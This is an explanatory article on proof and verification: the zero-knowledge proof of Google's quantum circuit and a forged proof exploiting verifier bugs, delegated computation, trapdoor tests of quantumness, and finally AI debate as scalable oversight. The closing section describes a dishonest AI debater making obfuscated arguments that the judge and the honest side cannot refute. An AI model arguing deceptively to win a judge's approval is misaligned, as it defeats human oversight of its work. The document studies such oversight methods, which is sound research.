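Deriving the test inputs from the circuit uses the Fiat–Shamir idea. If the circuit were wrong on more than 1% of inputs, it would pass all 9,024 tests with probability at most 0.99⁹⁰²⁴, or about 2⁻¹³⁰. The calculation is the same as for the graph of 100 edges, where a cheating prover also has at least a 1% chance of failing each round. A few wrong answers don't matter, because Shor's algorithm still works if a small fraction of the additions are wrong.

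The proof covers only point addition. Going from there to the full attack takes standard published methods, so this step is fairly safe. The claim that attracted the most attention, that a machine with fewer than half a million physical qubits could find a private key in about nine minutes, also depends on assumptions about future hardware, which no proof of this kind can establish. Babbush and colleagues point out that the final proof itself relies on elliptic curves, so a large quantum computer could forge it.

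### A forged proof with no Toffoli gates

Two weeks later, a security company produced a proof that appeared to beat Google's on every measure. Trail of Bits' *We beat Google’s zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* (2026) describes a circuit with 1,164 qubits and no Toffoli gates at all, which Google's own verifier accepted. The circuit actually used almost six million Toffoli gates and could not have run on a quantum computer. The company had exploited two bugs in the program that tested the circuits:

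- **Counting.** The program did not check whether the code for each operation was valid. Certain invalid codes made it skip the counter but still carry out the gate.
- **Reversibility.** A Toffoli gate flips one qubit if two others are both 1. The program allowed all three to be the same qubit, so that a 1 became 0 and a 0 stayed 0. This erases the qubit's value, which no reversible gate can do.

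SP1 had correctly proved that Google's compiled program ran on some hidden input and accepted it. But the program did not test what Google intended. The missing check on operation codes probably came from an attempt to save money, since every extra instruction makes the proof more expensive. Google fixed the bugs, and its scientific claims were unaffected. Trail of Bits concludes that zero-knowledge proofs don't remove the need for trust. People who would have relied on experts in quantum computing now have to rely on programming languages, compilers and proof software.

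### How long the secret lasted

Google's secret lasted about two months. In June, *Optimized Point Addition Circuits for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms* (Schrottenloher, 2026) gave a full design that uses about 1.5% more qubits and slightly fewer Toffoli gates than Google's. Craig Gidney, who had found Google's improvement, congratulated Schrottenloher the same day. In *The French have the Quantum Circuits* (2026), Gidney explains that the key ideas were already in his team's earlier papers and that he had not expected the secret to last the year.

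*ECDSA.Fail* (2026) describes a later open competition to perform the same addition step with fewer resources. In *Efficient Record-and-Replay Arithmetic for Quantum Elliptic-Curve Point Addition* (September 2026), Long, Pender and colleagues reported circuits from the competition that fall below the limits for Google's low-gate version. They tested their circuits on 100,000 new inputs, but caution that differences in counting and in the evidence of correctness rule out a strict comparison with Google's.

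Gidney enjoyed the experiment but recommends publishing such results openly from now on. Announcing a hidden solution attracts many more people to the problem, and knowing that a solution exists makes it easier to find. Criminals and governments also learn from the announcement whom to threaten for the secret.

Still, anyone could examine Google's claim, and Trail of Bits found the bugs because the simulator and the instructions for generating proofs were public. Outsiders cannot examine the discoveries behind the US government's warning of December 2026, which they have to take on trust. A zero-knowledge proof could change that if the attack takes little enough computation to run or simulate inside a proof system, but the proof would have to establish a precise claim about a particular cryptosystem.

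Removing interaction without relying on a hash function requires a different compromise. A classical theorem shows that a single message cannot be zero-knowledge for every efficiently checkable claim if false claims have no valid proofs and the two sides share no setup. Rahul Ilango avoids this limit by weakening the definition of zero-knowledge. His version requires only that nobody can rule out a simulator, in a certain logical sense, instead of requiring that one exist. Hall reports in Scientific American that Amit Sahai of the University of California, Los Angeles, considers Ilango's paper the field's most consequential in at least a decade.

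## Secrets held by the checker

In the colouring protocol, the verifier keeps no secrets. It announces a random edge, and the protocol works because the prover has already sealed the colours. Cryptographers call such a protocol public-coin, because the prover sees every random choice as soon as the verifier makes it. In a private-coin protocol, the verifier keeps some of its choices secret. A weak verifier can then test a much more powerful prover by asking questions whose answers it already knows. The test is reliable only while those choices stay secret, and even the verifier's "accept" or "reject" can reveal them.

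### Telling two graphs apart

Two graphs are isomorphic if relabelling the points of one gives the other. The relabelling is a witness, which anyone can check. Nobody knows a comparably short witness for the opposite claim, that no relabelling works. Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson found a protocol for it:

1. The verifier secretly flips a coin to pick one of the two graphs.
2. The verifier relabels the points of that graph at random and sends the result.
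3. The prover answers which graph it came from.
4. The verifier accepts if the answer matches the coin.

For example, let the first graph be the path 1–2–3–4 and the second a star with point 1 joined to the other three. If the verifier picks the star and the centre gets the label 3, it sends the edges 1–3, 2–3 and 3–4. The prover sees a point with three edges and answers "star". The difference can be much harder to find in large graphs, but a prover with enough computing power will always find it.

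If the prover is lying and the graphs are isomorphic, the relabelled graph is equally likely to have come from either one. Computing power doesn't help the prover tell which, so the protocol is a proof rather than an argument. A cheating prover guesses the verifier's coin correctly half the time and passes 20 rounds with probability 1 in 1,048,576. A prover who could see the coin would pass every time. The verifier can safely reveal the coin after each answer because the next round uses a new one.

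### Replacing secret coins with public ones

In *Private Coins versus Public Coins in Interactive Proof Systems*, Goldwasser and Sipser (1986) proved that secret coins are never strictly necessary, because any private-coin proof can be turned into a public-coin proof with almost the same number of rounds. In *On Prover-Efficient Public-Coin Emulation of Interactive Proofs*, Arnon and Rothblum use the graph problem to explain the idea.

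Count the graphs that the verifier might send. If a graph with n points has no symmetries, relabelling it gives n! different graphs. Two non-isomorphic graphs therefore give 2 × n! possible messages, while two isomorphic ones give only n!, because their lists coincide. The prover just has to show that the set of possible messages is large. For graphs with seven points, it has either 10,080 members or 5,040, and the protocol could run as follows:

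1. The verifier openly picks a random hash function with 14-bit outputs and a random 14-bit target.
2. The prover looks for a possible message whose hash equals the target.
3. The prover sends this message together with the relabelling that produces it, and the verifier checks both.

If the graphs are isomorphic, at most 5,040 of the 16,384 targets have a match, so the prover succeeds at most 31% of the time. If the graphs are not isomorphic, a suitable family of hash functions guarantees success at least 42% of the time. After enough rounds, the verifier can tell the two cases apart by counting successes.

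The drawback is that the prover has to search for a relabelled version of the graph with the right hash. A graph with 50 points and no symmetries has about 3 × 10⁶⁴ relabelled versions. A prover with a fast method of recognising relabelled graphs could answer the original question at once, but would still have no obvious way to find a version with the right hash except to try them. The theorem allows this because it lets the honest prover have unlimited computing power, which a company that sells computing time does not have.

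A better conversion would not avoid this extra work in general. Salil Vadhan showed in 2000 that if one-way functions exist, there are protocols that no black-box conversion can make public-coin while keeping the honest prover efficient. Arnon and Rothblum extended this to proofs whose honest prover runs in polynomial time. They also proved a rough converse, that if one-way functions of a certain kind do not exist, an efficient conversion is possible for essentially every such proof with a small enough soundness error. The practical value of secret coins therefore depends on much the same assumption as the rest of cryptography. Conversion takes little computation if the verifier flips very few coins. With 20 coins, for instance, the prover can go through all 1,048,576 outcomes.

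Secret coins also make very short answers useful. In the graph protocol, the prover replies with a single bit per round. With public coins, a verifier that receives only about log n bits from the prover could have solved the problem alone. *On quantum interactive proofs with a laconic prover* (2026) extends this result to certain two-message proofs with quantum public coins, including those with a one-bit answer. According to *Finite State Verifiers with Both Private and Public Coins*, even a constant number of secret coins also considerably enlarges the set of claims that a verifier with a fixed amount of memory can check.

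### Checking a server with a secret row of numbers

In delegated computation, a client with a weak device asks a server to compute F(x) and wants to check the result with much less work than computing it would take. A secret makes the check easy if F only multiplies x by a fixed matrix A modulo a prime p.

The client first picks a secret random row s and computes t = sA, which it does just once. For each input x, the server returns y, and the client checks that t · x = s · y, where the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. If A has 10,000 rows and columns, each check takes 20,000 multiplications instead of the 100 million needed to compute Ax directly.

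Working modulo 23, let A have the rows (3, 5) and (7, 2), and let s = (4, 9). Then t = sA = (6, 15). For x = (2, 6), an honest server returns y = Ax = (13, 3). The client computes t · x = 6 × 2 + 15 × 6 = 102 and s · y = 4 × 13 + 9 × 3 = 79. Both equal 10 modulo 23, so the client accepts y.

Any particular wrong answer passes for only one in 23 choices of s. But a server that knows s can add (9, −4) to the correct answer to get (22, 22), which is wrong but passes the check because 4 × 9 − 9 × 4 = 0.

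### Delegating any computation

*Non-Interactive Verifiable Computing* (Gennaro, Gentry and Parno, 2009) showed how to do this for any function F, using a technique of Andrew Yao's called a garbled circuit.

**Preparation.** The client writes F as a circuit of simple gates. For each wire it picks two random labels of, say, 128 bits, one for the value 0 and one for the value 1. For each gate it makes an encrypted table. Someone with one label for each input wire can use the table to get the matching label for the output wire, but not the other one. The client gives the tables to the server and keeps the list of labels secret.

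In the computation stage, the client sends the labels for the bits of x. The server works through the tables gate by gate and returns the output labels.

The client looks up the labels that the server returns in its own list. If an output bit should be 0, the server has found only the label for 0. To claim that the bit is 1, it would have to guess the label for 1, which is another 128-bit number.

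Tables used this way are safe for only one input, because labels for two different inputs would let the server open entries it should not see. The client therefore encrypts the labels with fully homomorphic encryption before sending them, which lets the server compute on data it cannot read, and uses a new key for each input. The server evaluates the whole circuit inside the encryption and never learns x or F(x). Checking takes time proportional to the length of the output, but preparation takes time proportional to the size of the circuit, so the client saves time only if it needs F for many inputs.

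*Improved Delegation of Computation using Fully Homomorphic Encryption* (Chung, Kalai and Vadhan, 2010) uses planted test questions instead. In the simplest version, the client picks a random input r in advance and computes F(r). When the real input x arrives, the client sends x and r in random order and accepts the answer for x if the answer for r is correct. If x is random too, a server that wants to falsify only F(x) has to guess which input is x, and it guesses wrong half the time.

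Real inputs are rarely random, so the client encrypts them. The test becomes an encryption of zeros, which the server can't tell from an encryption of x. The client has already run the encrypted version of F on the test. With 20 such pairs, each in its own random order, a cheating server again has about one chance in a million of succeeding. Each test works only once, because a server that recognises an old test can answer it correctly and falsify everything else. A second layer of encryption around the whole exchange hides the tests and makes them reusable. The client then needs only a short secret key and no large tables on the server, though it still has to compute F on the tests in advance.

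### One server in place of several

In *How to Delegate Computations*, Kalai, Raz and Rothblum (2013) remove the computationally intensive preparation. For a computation of t steps on an input of length n, the client's work is n times a polynomial in log t. Their method starts from a proof system in which a verifier separately questions several provers who cannot communicate. A few short questions are enough because false answers are hard to keep consistent.

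A client with only one server can imitate several provers kept in separate rooms. The client encrypts each question under a different key, and the server computes an encrypted answer to each question without decrypting it. The client then decrypts the answers with its secret keys and checks them as if they had come from different provers.

Kalai (2018), in *Delegating Computation via No-Signaling Strategies*, explains why this was long only a heuristic and why it turned out to be insecure for some proof systems. Encryption ensures that the answer to one question reveals nothing about the other questions, but the answers can still be correlated. Suppose there are two questions, each a single bit, and the answers are random bits that agree unless both questions are 1, in which case they differ. Neither answer on its own reveals anything about the other question. Yet two suspects in separate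 rooms, even with a plan agreed beforehand, could satisfy this rule for at most three of the four pairs of questions.

Kalai, Raz and Rothblum therefore designed a multi-prover system that remains sound even when the provers' answers are coordinated in this way. Encrypting the questions requires only private information retrieval, which lets someone fetch a database entry without revealing which one.

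### The verifier rejection problem

If a client uses the same secret key many times, its verdicts can leak the key. Suppose a server returns answers with 1,000 positions, and the client always checks the same 100 secret positions. The check should catch servers that falsify many positions. A server that falsifies 50 at random escapes only about once in 220 attempts.

A server can instead falsify a different position in each run. If the client rejects, that position is in the secret set. After 1,000 runs and 100 rejections, the server has identified the whole set and can falsify the other 900 positions undetected. It can also start sooner, since after about 56 runs it will have found about 50 unchecked positions, which it can then falsify together.

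The garbled circuit has the same weakness. Suppose the server knows from the context that an output bit should be 0. Working inside the encryption, it can return the correct label if the label's first bit is 1 and nonsense otherwise, then learn that bit from the verdict. After 128 runs it knows the whole label for 0, and it can learn the label for 1 in another 128 runs where the output should be 1. It can then encrypt whichever label it chooses with the client's public key. The reaction attacks on McEliece work similarly, but the verdicts reveal a message rather than a key.

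In some schemes, a prover who sees the verdicts on enough malicious proofs can learn the verifier's entire secret key and then prove false claims. *Non-Interactive Delegation for Low-Space Non-Deterministic Computation* (Badrinarayanan, Khurana and colleagues, 2018) calls this the verifier rejection problem.

### Keeping the check sound

The simplest remedy is a fresh secret for each run, as in the graph protocol. If the client picks 100 new positions every time, a single false position still passes 90% of the time, but knowing that it passed doesn't help the server in the next run. With garbled circuits, a fresh secret means repeating the computationally intensive preparation. Chung and colleagues reduce the client's work by delegating the preparation too. The client sends encrypted random numbers, and a server does the preparation on them without decrypting them, then uses a four-message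 argument to show that it did so correctly.

They also describe a version in which the client keeps several secret keys and prepares replacements in the background during ordinary runs, so it always has a fresh key as long as rejections are not too frequent. This version is meant for accidental errors, such as faulty transmissions. If the server is cheating, they think the client should stop using it and find another.

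Keeping the verdict secret requires no extra computation, but it is hard in practice because a client that resends a job or refuses to pay reveals that it rejected the answer.

The matrix check withstands a server that sees every verdict, even though s never changes. If p is 2⁶¹ − 1, any wrong answer fails for all but about one in 2⁶¹ choices of s. The server can predict the rejection before submitting the answer, so it learns almost nothing from the verdict. It could submit a million wrong answers and still have less than one chance in two trillion that any of them passes. The spot-check doesn't withstand such a server, because its verdict on an answer with one false position depends heavily on which positions the client chose. In a reusable scheme, nearly all keys must give the same verdict on any answer the server can construct.

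*Delegation of Computation without Rejection Problem from Designated Verifier CS-Proofs* (Goldwasser, Lin and Rubinstein, 2011) gives a scheme for all polynomial-time computations that remains sound when the server learns the checker's earlier verdicts. It uses two messages per computation and needs no preparation. Its security depends partly on a new "knowledge of exponent" assumption. In the basic form of such an assumption, anyone who is given g and h and produces the pair gᶻ and hᶻ must know z. This claim about how attackers compute is harder to test than a claim that a particular problem is hard.

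### Arguments that convince only one person

A designated-verifier argument is one that only the holder of a particular secret key can check. The delegation schemes above all work this way, and their records don't convince anyone else because the client could have forged them. In the matrix scheme, the client knows s, so it could have written down the false answer (22, 22). With a garbled circuit, the client knows both labels for every output, so it can produce an accepted answer, true or false. An outsider has no more reason to believe such a record than to believe the output of a simulator.

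Relying on a secret to check answers is a disadvantage in a dispute. A client that catches a server cheating cannot prove it to a court without having someone recompute F, and an honest server cannot prove that the client rejected a correct answer either.

Sometimes the prover wants a proof that convinces only the checker. Suppose Alice sends Bob a confidential price offer. She wants him to be sure that it came from her, but not to be able to prove this to her competitors, as he could with an ordinary signature. Alice can instead prove that she knows either her own secret key or Bob's. Bob knows that he didn't write the proof and hasn't given his key away, so he concludes that Alice wrote it, but anyone else has to consider that Bob might have written it.

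Alice can do this with Schnorr's protocol. She answers honestly for her own key and constructs the conversation for Bob's key backwards, as a simulator would. The two challenges must add up to a hash value, so she can choose only one of them freely. Bob could produce the same kind of proof with the roles of the keys reversed. Alice must be sure that Bob knows his secret key, because otherwise he could not have forged the proof and outsiders would have reason to believe it.

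In a stronger version, outsiders can't tell whether the signature came from Alice or another signer. *Non-Delegatable Strong Designated Verifier Signature Using a Trusted Third Party without Pairings* traces this idea to a 1996 paper by Jakobsson, Sako and Impagliazzo.

### Arguments that anyone can check

If anyone can check an argument, the server can work out the verdict itself, so seeing the client's verdict gives it no new information. In *How to Delegate and Verify in Public*, Parno, Raykova and Vaikuntanathan imagine a clinic where a doctor prepares a computationally demanding data analysis once. The lab assistants then send patients' data to a server, and the patients check the results without involving the doctor or the assistants.

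Their scheme uses attribute-based encryption, in which a sender attaches an input x to each encrypted message and a key for F opens the message only if F(x) = 1. The doctor gives the server a key for F. To ask for F(x), an assistant encrypts a random message under x and publishes the value of a one-way function on that message. If F(x) = 1, the server can decrypt the message and return it, and anyone can check it by applying the one-way function and comparing the result with the published value. If F(x) = 0, the server can't find the message. The assistant also sends a second random message that opens only if F(x) = 0, so the server can't pass off a refusal to answer as the result F(x) = 0.

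The patients have to trust the doctor's preparation, but nobody needs a long-term secret to check results. With the encryption available when the paper appeared, the scheme was efficient only for functions that short logical formulas can express.

| Scheme | Client's preparation | Who can check | If the server sees verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gennaro and colleagues | About the size of the circuit for F | Client | Needs a new preparation after a rejection |
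| Chung and colleagues, delegated preparation | Small, but takes four messages | Client | Needs a new key after a rejection |
| Goldwasser and colleagues, second scheme | None | Client | Remains sound |
| Parno and colleagues | Once for each function | Anyone | Remains sound |

For a long time, publicly checkable arguments for general computations required stronger assumptions than privately checkable ones, such as treating a hash function as random (as in the Fiat–Shamir transformation), knowledge assumptions or obfuscation. One protocol in *Publicly Verifiable Non-Interactive Arguments for Delegating Computation* (Paneth and Rothblum, 2014) depends on the hardness of a search problem about graded encodings, which allow limited arithmetic on hidden values. In 2021, Arka Rai Choudhuri, Abhishek Jain and Zhengzhong Jin constructed short, publicly checkable arguments for all deterministic polynomial-time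 computations using only LWE, a standard assumption.

Claims that depend on a witness are harder to handle. Craig Gentry and Daniel Wichs proved that no black-box proof from standard assumptions can establish the security of short non-interactive arguments for every efficiently checkable claim. Badrinarayanan and colleagues found a large class of claims to which this limit does not apply. One example is the claim that some of a million given numbers add up to a particular total. The witness has a million bits, one for each number, showing which to include, but someone checking it only has to remember a running sum. In their scheme, the length of the argument depends on the memory needed to check the witness rather than on the witness's length. Only the holder of the secret key can check the argument, and the scheme still has the verifier rejection problem.

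## Testing a quantum computer with a trapdoor

An ordinary, or classical, computer cannot in general predict what a large quantum computer will output, but it can test one if it holds a trapdoor. *Simpler Proofs of Quantumness* (Brakerski, Koppula and colleagues, 2020) compares this test with two alternatives. A quantum computer could show that it is quantum by factoring a large number, but that takes a much bigger machine than anyone has. It could also produce random samples that seem hard to imitate classically, but every known way of checking them takes exponential time. A test with a trapdoor is quick to check and requires fewer resources from the device than factoring does.

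### Claws

The test needs a function that sends exactly two inputs to each output. Two inputs with the same output form a claw. The function is trapdoor claw-free if no efficient algorithm can find a claw from the public description, but someone with the trapdoor can compute both inputs from any output.

Rabin's squaring function behaves this way if we keep only inputs up to N/2 that share no factor with N. With N = 77, the inputs 10 and 32 form a claw, since both give 23. Finding a claw is as hard as factoring N.

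Other claw-free functions come from LWE, the problem of finding s from A and sA + e, where e is a row of small errors. In the version laboratories have used, the input is a bit b and a row x, and the output is xA + b(sA + e), rounded to remove the errors. The inputs (0, x) and (1, x − s) then almost always give the same output, so anyone who finds a claw can subtract to get s.

### The 2018 test

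Brakerski, Christiano and colleagues (2018), in *A Cryptographic Test of Quantumness and Certifiable Randomness*, proposed the following test:

1. The verifier generates a claw-free function f with its trapdoor, and sends the device only f.
2. The device returns an output y.
3. The verifier flips a coin and asks for either a preimage of y or an equation that links both preimages.
4. If the verifier asked for a preimage, the device returns some x, and the verifier checks that f(x) = y. If the verifier asked for an equation, the device returns a string of bits d that are not all 0. The verifier uses the trapdoor to compute both preimages, x₀ and x₁, and checks that ⟨d, x₀⟩ = ⟨d, x₁⟩ modulo 2.

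A quantum device can answer either question. It prepares a superposition, a quantum state that combines all possible inputs. It then computes f on this state and measures only the output. If the output is 23, the device is left with a superposition of 10 and 32, or 001010 and 100000 in binary. Measuring this superposition directly gives one of the two inputs at random and destroys the other.

To get an equation, the device measures the superposition in a different way, called the Hadamard basis. Each preimage then contributes +1 to a string d if the two have an even number of 1s in common, and −1 if the number is odd. If the contributions cancel, the device never returns that d:

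| d | 1s in common with 001010 | 1s in common with 100000 | Contributions | Can the device return d? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100010 | 1 | 1 | −1, −1 | Yes |
| 001010 | 2 | 0 | +1, +1 | Yes |
| 100000 | 0 | 1 | +1, −1 | No |
| 000010 | 1 | 0 | −1, +1 | No |

Every string that the device can return therefore passes the check, although the device has learned neither 10 nor 32.

### Why a classical device fails

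A classical device can pick x, compute y = f(x), and pass the preimage test every time. But it has only one preimage, so it has to guess the equation and is right about half the time.

Suppose a classical device reliably passed both tests. Someone could record its preimage for y, rewind it to the moment just after it returned y, and ask for an equation instead. They would then have a preimage and a valid equation for the same y. Brakerski and colleagues prove that if LWE is hard, no efficient algorithm, even a quantum one, can produce such a pair with probability noticeably above one half. They call this the adaptive hardcore bit property, because it holds even if the algorithm chooses d itself.

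A quantum device cannot be used in this way. Returning a preimage destroys the superposition the device would need for the equation, and the device cannot copy the superposition beforehand. Starting again almost always gives a different y. The device can therefore answer whichever question the verifier asks without breaking LWE.

The rewinding argument also gives a numerical limit on how well a classical device can do. Suppose the device passes the preimage test with probability p and the equation test with probability q. After rewinding, both answers are right with probability at least p + q − 1. But even when the preimage is right, the equation is right only about half the time, so this probability is at most about p/2. So p + 2q can exceed 2 by at most a negligible amount. The device that guesses equations scores 1 + 2 × ½ = 2, and a perfect quantum device scores 3.

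The same test can certify random numbers. A device that could predict which preimage it would return could not also reliably produce valid equations, so a device that passes must choose between the two preimages at least partly at random. The verifier mostly asks for preimages, but it mixes in equation tests at secret times and sends a new function after each equation test. If the verifier kept the same function, the device could reuse one y, one preimage and one guessed equation, and with probability one half it would pass every test without producing any randomness.

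### Versions with other functions or fewer messages

Rabin's function has no proven adaptive hardcore bit, so a test that uses it has to be longer. *On the Construction of Trapdoor Claw-Free Functions with Certifiable Key* (2026) describes a protocol in which the verifier sends a random string r after receiving y. The device stores the inner product of r with its superposed preimages in one extra qubit, measures the other qubits, and reports the result. This leaves the extra qubit in one of four states, and the verifier uses the trapdoor to work out which. It then asks the device to measure that qubit in one of two ways, knowing which result is more likely. A perfect quantum device gives the more likely result about 85% of the time, compared with at most 75% for a classical device that always passes the preimage test.

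This version relies on factoring being hard, which it wouldn't be for a large quantum computer. The test still works, because a device that passes by running Shor's algorithm is still a quantum computer. But certifying random numbers requires a function that the device itself can't break.

All these protocols require the device to preserve its superposition until the next question arrives. Brakerski, Koppula and colleagues avoid this with a one-round test that includes a hash of each preimage in the equation. A classical device would need both preimages to compute both hashes, so the verifier no longer has to ask for a preimage. The proof treats the hash function as random. *Verifiable quantum advantage in extremely low depth* (2026) gives another one-round test that uses a knowledge assumption instead. The verifier sends one of two kinds of function, which the device cannot tell apart, and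 uses a different check for each.

### Laboratory runs

*Interactive Proofs of Quantumness via Mid-Circuit Measurements* (Zhu, Kahanamoku-Meyer and colleagues, 2021) reports the first interactive tests on a trapped-ion computer, with up to 11 qubits and 145 gates. The researchers measured some ions without disturbing the others by moving the two groups about half a millimetre apart. *Experimental implementation of an efficient test of quantumness* (Lewis, Zhu and colleagues, 2022) reports running the one-round test with a simple hash function on 11 qubits.

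| Experiment | Function | Score | Classical limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues, interactive | LWE, four instances | 2.08 to 2.18 | 2 |
| Zhu and colleagues, interactive | Squaring modulo 8 | 4.06 | 4 |
| Zhu and colleagues, all measurements at the end | Squaring modulo 15 and 16 | 4.13 and 4.09 | 4 |
| Zhu and colleagues, all measurements at the end | Squaring modulo 21 | 3.66 | 4 |
| Lewis and colleagues, one round | LWE, four instances | 69% to 78% correct | 50% |

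The best interactive LWE run passed 76% of preimage tests and 71% of equation tests. For squaring, the score is the preimage success rate plus four times the success rate on the final measurement. In the interactive squaring run, Zhu and colleagues discarded more than half the attempts because noise had produced an impossible value of y. For squaring modulo 21, the circuit was too long for the hardware, and the device scored below the classical limit.

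A classical computer could simulate all of these runs. The LWE secret in the one-round experiment had two bits, so anyone could find it by trying four possibilities. Lewis and colleagues say that their result certifies quantum behaviour, not an advantage over classical computers. They estimate that showing an advantage would take about 1,000 qubits and 100,000 layers of gates, while Zhu and colleagues estimate about 1,600 qubits. *How to Verify that a Small Device is Quantum, Unconditionally* (2025) still described a convincing demonstration as elusive, because every known test was either inefficient to check or beyond current technology.

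### Verifying any quantum computation

Passing the 2018 test shows that a device is quantum, but not that it has correctly answered a question someone wants answered. *Classical Verification of Quantum Computations* (Mahadev, 2018) extended the method to check answers to any yes-or-no problem that a quantum computer can solve efficiently.

She starts from a known translation. For any such problem, one can describe a system of qubits that has a low-energy state if the answer is yes and none if the answer is no. The low-energy state serves as a witness. Someone with quantum equipment could check it by measuring each qubit either directly or in the Hadamard basis. A classical verifier has to make the device do the measuring, without letting it know which measurements matter:

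1. The verifier secretly chooses a measurement for each qubit. It sends a claw-free function for a Hadamard measurement and a one-to-one function for a direct one. If LWE is hard, the device cannot tell them apart.
2. The device links each qubit of its state to the corresponding function and returns the outputs, which commit it to that state.
3. The verifier chooses at random between a test round and a Hadamard round. In a test round, the device returns preimages, and the verifier checks them.
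4. In a Hadamard round, the device measures everything in the Hadamard basis. The verifier uses the trapdoors to decode the results and estimate the energy.

For a qubit with a one-to-one function, the committed output already determines the result of the direct measurement, and the verifier uses the trapdoor to recover it. For a qubit with a claw-free function, the verifier needs both preimages to correct the bit the device reports.

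According to *Classical Verification of Quantum Computations with Efficient Verifier* (2019), anyone can check the test round, but one run may accept a false claim with probability up to about 3/4. Reducing this below one in a million takes 49 runs. Each qubit of the state also needs many auxiliary qubits to compute a secure function. Earlier protocols use many copies of the state and destroy them all, which is a serious obstacle if the prover has only one copy and can't make more. *How to Classically Verify a Quantum Cat without Killing it* (Kalai, Khurana and Raizes, 2026) gives a protocol that needs one copy and returns it almost undisturbed.

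Stricker, Carrasco and colleagues (2022), in *Towards experimental classical verification of quantum computation*, tried a simplified version on eight trapped-ion qubits. Their functions had two-bit inputs and outputs, so they gave no security. They used the protocol to check whether a one-qubit operation, set by an angle, would give 0 with probability above 60%. The correct answer is yes up to about 39 degrees, but noise kept the protocol from confirming this beyond about 11 degrees. They estimated the state's fidelity at 94.5% when they measured it directly and 85.2% when they measured it through the protocol, so checking the computation required more accurate hardware than performing it.

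### The Shepherd–Bremner test

In 2008 Dan Shepherd and Michael Bremner proposed a test that needs much simpler circuits. The verifier uses a table of bits to describe a circuit and hides a secret string s in the table. The rows that have an odd number of 1s in common with s form a particular error-correcting code, and the other rows disguise it. The verifier checks only what percentage of the strings the device returns have an inner product of 0 with s. An ideal quantum device that runs the circuit achieves about 85%, while the best classical strategy that Shepherd and Bremner knew achieved 75%.

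Kahanamoku-Meyer (2019), in *Forging quantum data*, turned the 75% strategy into a way to find s. The strategy picks two random strings, d and e, and adds up all rows of the table whose inner products with d and e are both 1. The sum has inner product 0 with s three times out of four. Kahanamoku-Meyer kept d fixed and changed only e:

1. For half of all choices of d, every sum then has inner product 0 with s.
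2. Each sum gives a linear equation for the bits of s, and solving enough of them leaves only a few candidates.
3. The attacker recognises the right candidate because it picks out rows that form the expected code. If none does, the attacker tries another d.

He tested the attack on 1,000 circuits of each size, up to hundreds of qubits, and recovered every secret using a single processor thread. He also found the secret string in a $25 challenge that Shepherd and Bremner had posted online. Anyone who knows a circuit's secret string s can generate strings that pass the check without a quantum computer.

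The attack does not contradict earlier evidence that simulating these circuits is hard. A cheater did not need to simulate them, because the verifier checked only for a bias that anyone who knew s could fake. Such a test is secure only if the verifier's secret stays hidden. Kahanamoku-Meyer therefore recommends tests that are provably hard to pass under a well-studied assumption. The 2018 test meets this standard if LWE is hard, and the lattice attacks of 2026 did not weaken unstructured LWE, but the device must run larger circuits.

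Others tried to keep the simple circuits and hide the secret better. *Anti-Forging Quantum Data* (2020) generalised the test and added features meant to prevent forgery. *Instantaneous Quantum Polynomial-Time Sampling and Verifiable Quantum Advantage* (2023) introduced a broader "stabilizer scheme", generalised Kahanamoku-Meyer's attack, and conjectured that the new scheme was secure. Later that year David Gross and Dominik Hangleiter recovered the 300-bit secret from a challenge that the scheme's designers had published.

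### Large experiments without a trapdoor

The larger experiments of 2025 and 2026 use other kinds of check. *Certified randomness using a trapped-ion quantum processor* (2025) reports generating random numbers on a quantum computer, but verifying the samples required supercomputers. In September 2026 ScienceAlert reported on a game in which a player must produce the complement of an answer chosen by a referee. A quantum computer beat the classical limit with strings of up to 37 bits, but it ran both the referee and the player.

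In July 2026 IBM and the University of Chicago announced a computation beyond the practical reach of classical computers. The University of Chicago's *IBM, UChicago demonstrate ‘quantum advantage,’ outperforming traditional computers with a quantum computer* describes a 15-minute run with 70 error-protected qubits and 468 T gates, a type of gate that makes circuits harder to simulate. The researchers used error detection built into the circuit, rather than a secret, to judge how faithfully the machine had run it.

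Qiu, Qing and colleagues (2026), in *Classical sampling of verifiable graph-state quantum advantage experiments*, have since reproduced two circuits that others had posted to demonstrate a test with built-in error detection on IBM hardware. Eight graphics processors produced better samples than the quantum computer in a comparable or shorter time. This does not settle the claim about the run with 468 T gates, but it exposes a difficulty in designing such tests. T gates can go only where the error detection cannot detect them, which tends to be near the end of the circuit, where they make classical simulation only slightly harder.

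## AI debate when neither side can find the flaw

An ordinary computer can use a secret trapdoor to test a quantum computer, but people who judge an AI system's work usually have no such secret. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) defines scalable oversight as the problem of giving AI systems accurate feedback during training when human judges have limited skill and time.

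One proposed solution is AI debate, in which two AI systems argue about an answer and a human judge decides which is right. The judge can settle arguments far too long to read if the honest debater can point to the mistake in a false one. But a dishonest debater can sometimes make an obfuscated argument, which both sides know is wrong even though neither can efficiently find the flaw.

### How debate is meant to work

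Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in 2018. One AI system, Alice, gives an answer, and another, Bob, attacks it. A judge decides who wins, and training rewards the winner. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a large change to a computer program. Bob claims that one function returns the wrong value for a certain input. Alice defends the value by going through the function step by step, and Bob disputes a step that calls a software library. Alice cites the library's documentation, and Bob replies that the documentation describes a different version from the one in use. The judge now has to check only a version number.

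To prove theorems about debate, researchers replace the judge with an oracle that answers any yes-or-no question. The debaters and the checking procedure can question the oracle but cannot see how it reaches its answers. A good protocol requires very few questions.

Irving, Christiano and Amodei proved that if the debaters have unlimited computing power, debate lets a polynomial-time judge settle any question that a computer can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long the computation takes. But the honest debater has to recognise at every step which of the opponent's claims is false. Real AI systems have limited computing power and may be unable to do this.

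In 2024, Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras published a protocol for debaters with limited computing power. Alice writes out her whole argument in steps that a person could judge, Bob checks each one, and the judge examines only the step that Bob disputes. This saves the judge's time, but it works only for arguments short enough for an AI system to write out in full.

### Experiments with human debaters

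In late 2019, a team at OpenAI tested debate with people in all the roles. *Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes debates about physics problems that the debaters understood well and the judges found confusing. One problem asks whether the water level rises, falls or stays the same when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble melts. One debater honestly defended the right answer, and the other defended a clearly worse one. The team wanted judges to choose correctly more than 90% of the time after reading for at most ten minutes.

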